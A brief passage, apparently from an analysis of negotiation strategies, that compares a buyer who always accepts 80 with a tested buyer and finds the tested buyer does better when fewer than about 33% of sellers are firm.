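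A buyer who always accepted 80 would have a band of 0.8 to 7.5 on the same test. The tested buyer does better than this buyer if fewer than about 33% of sellers are firm, and slightly worse if more are.
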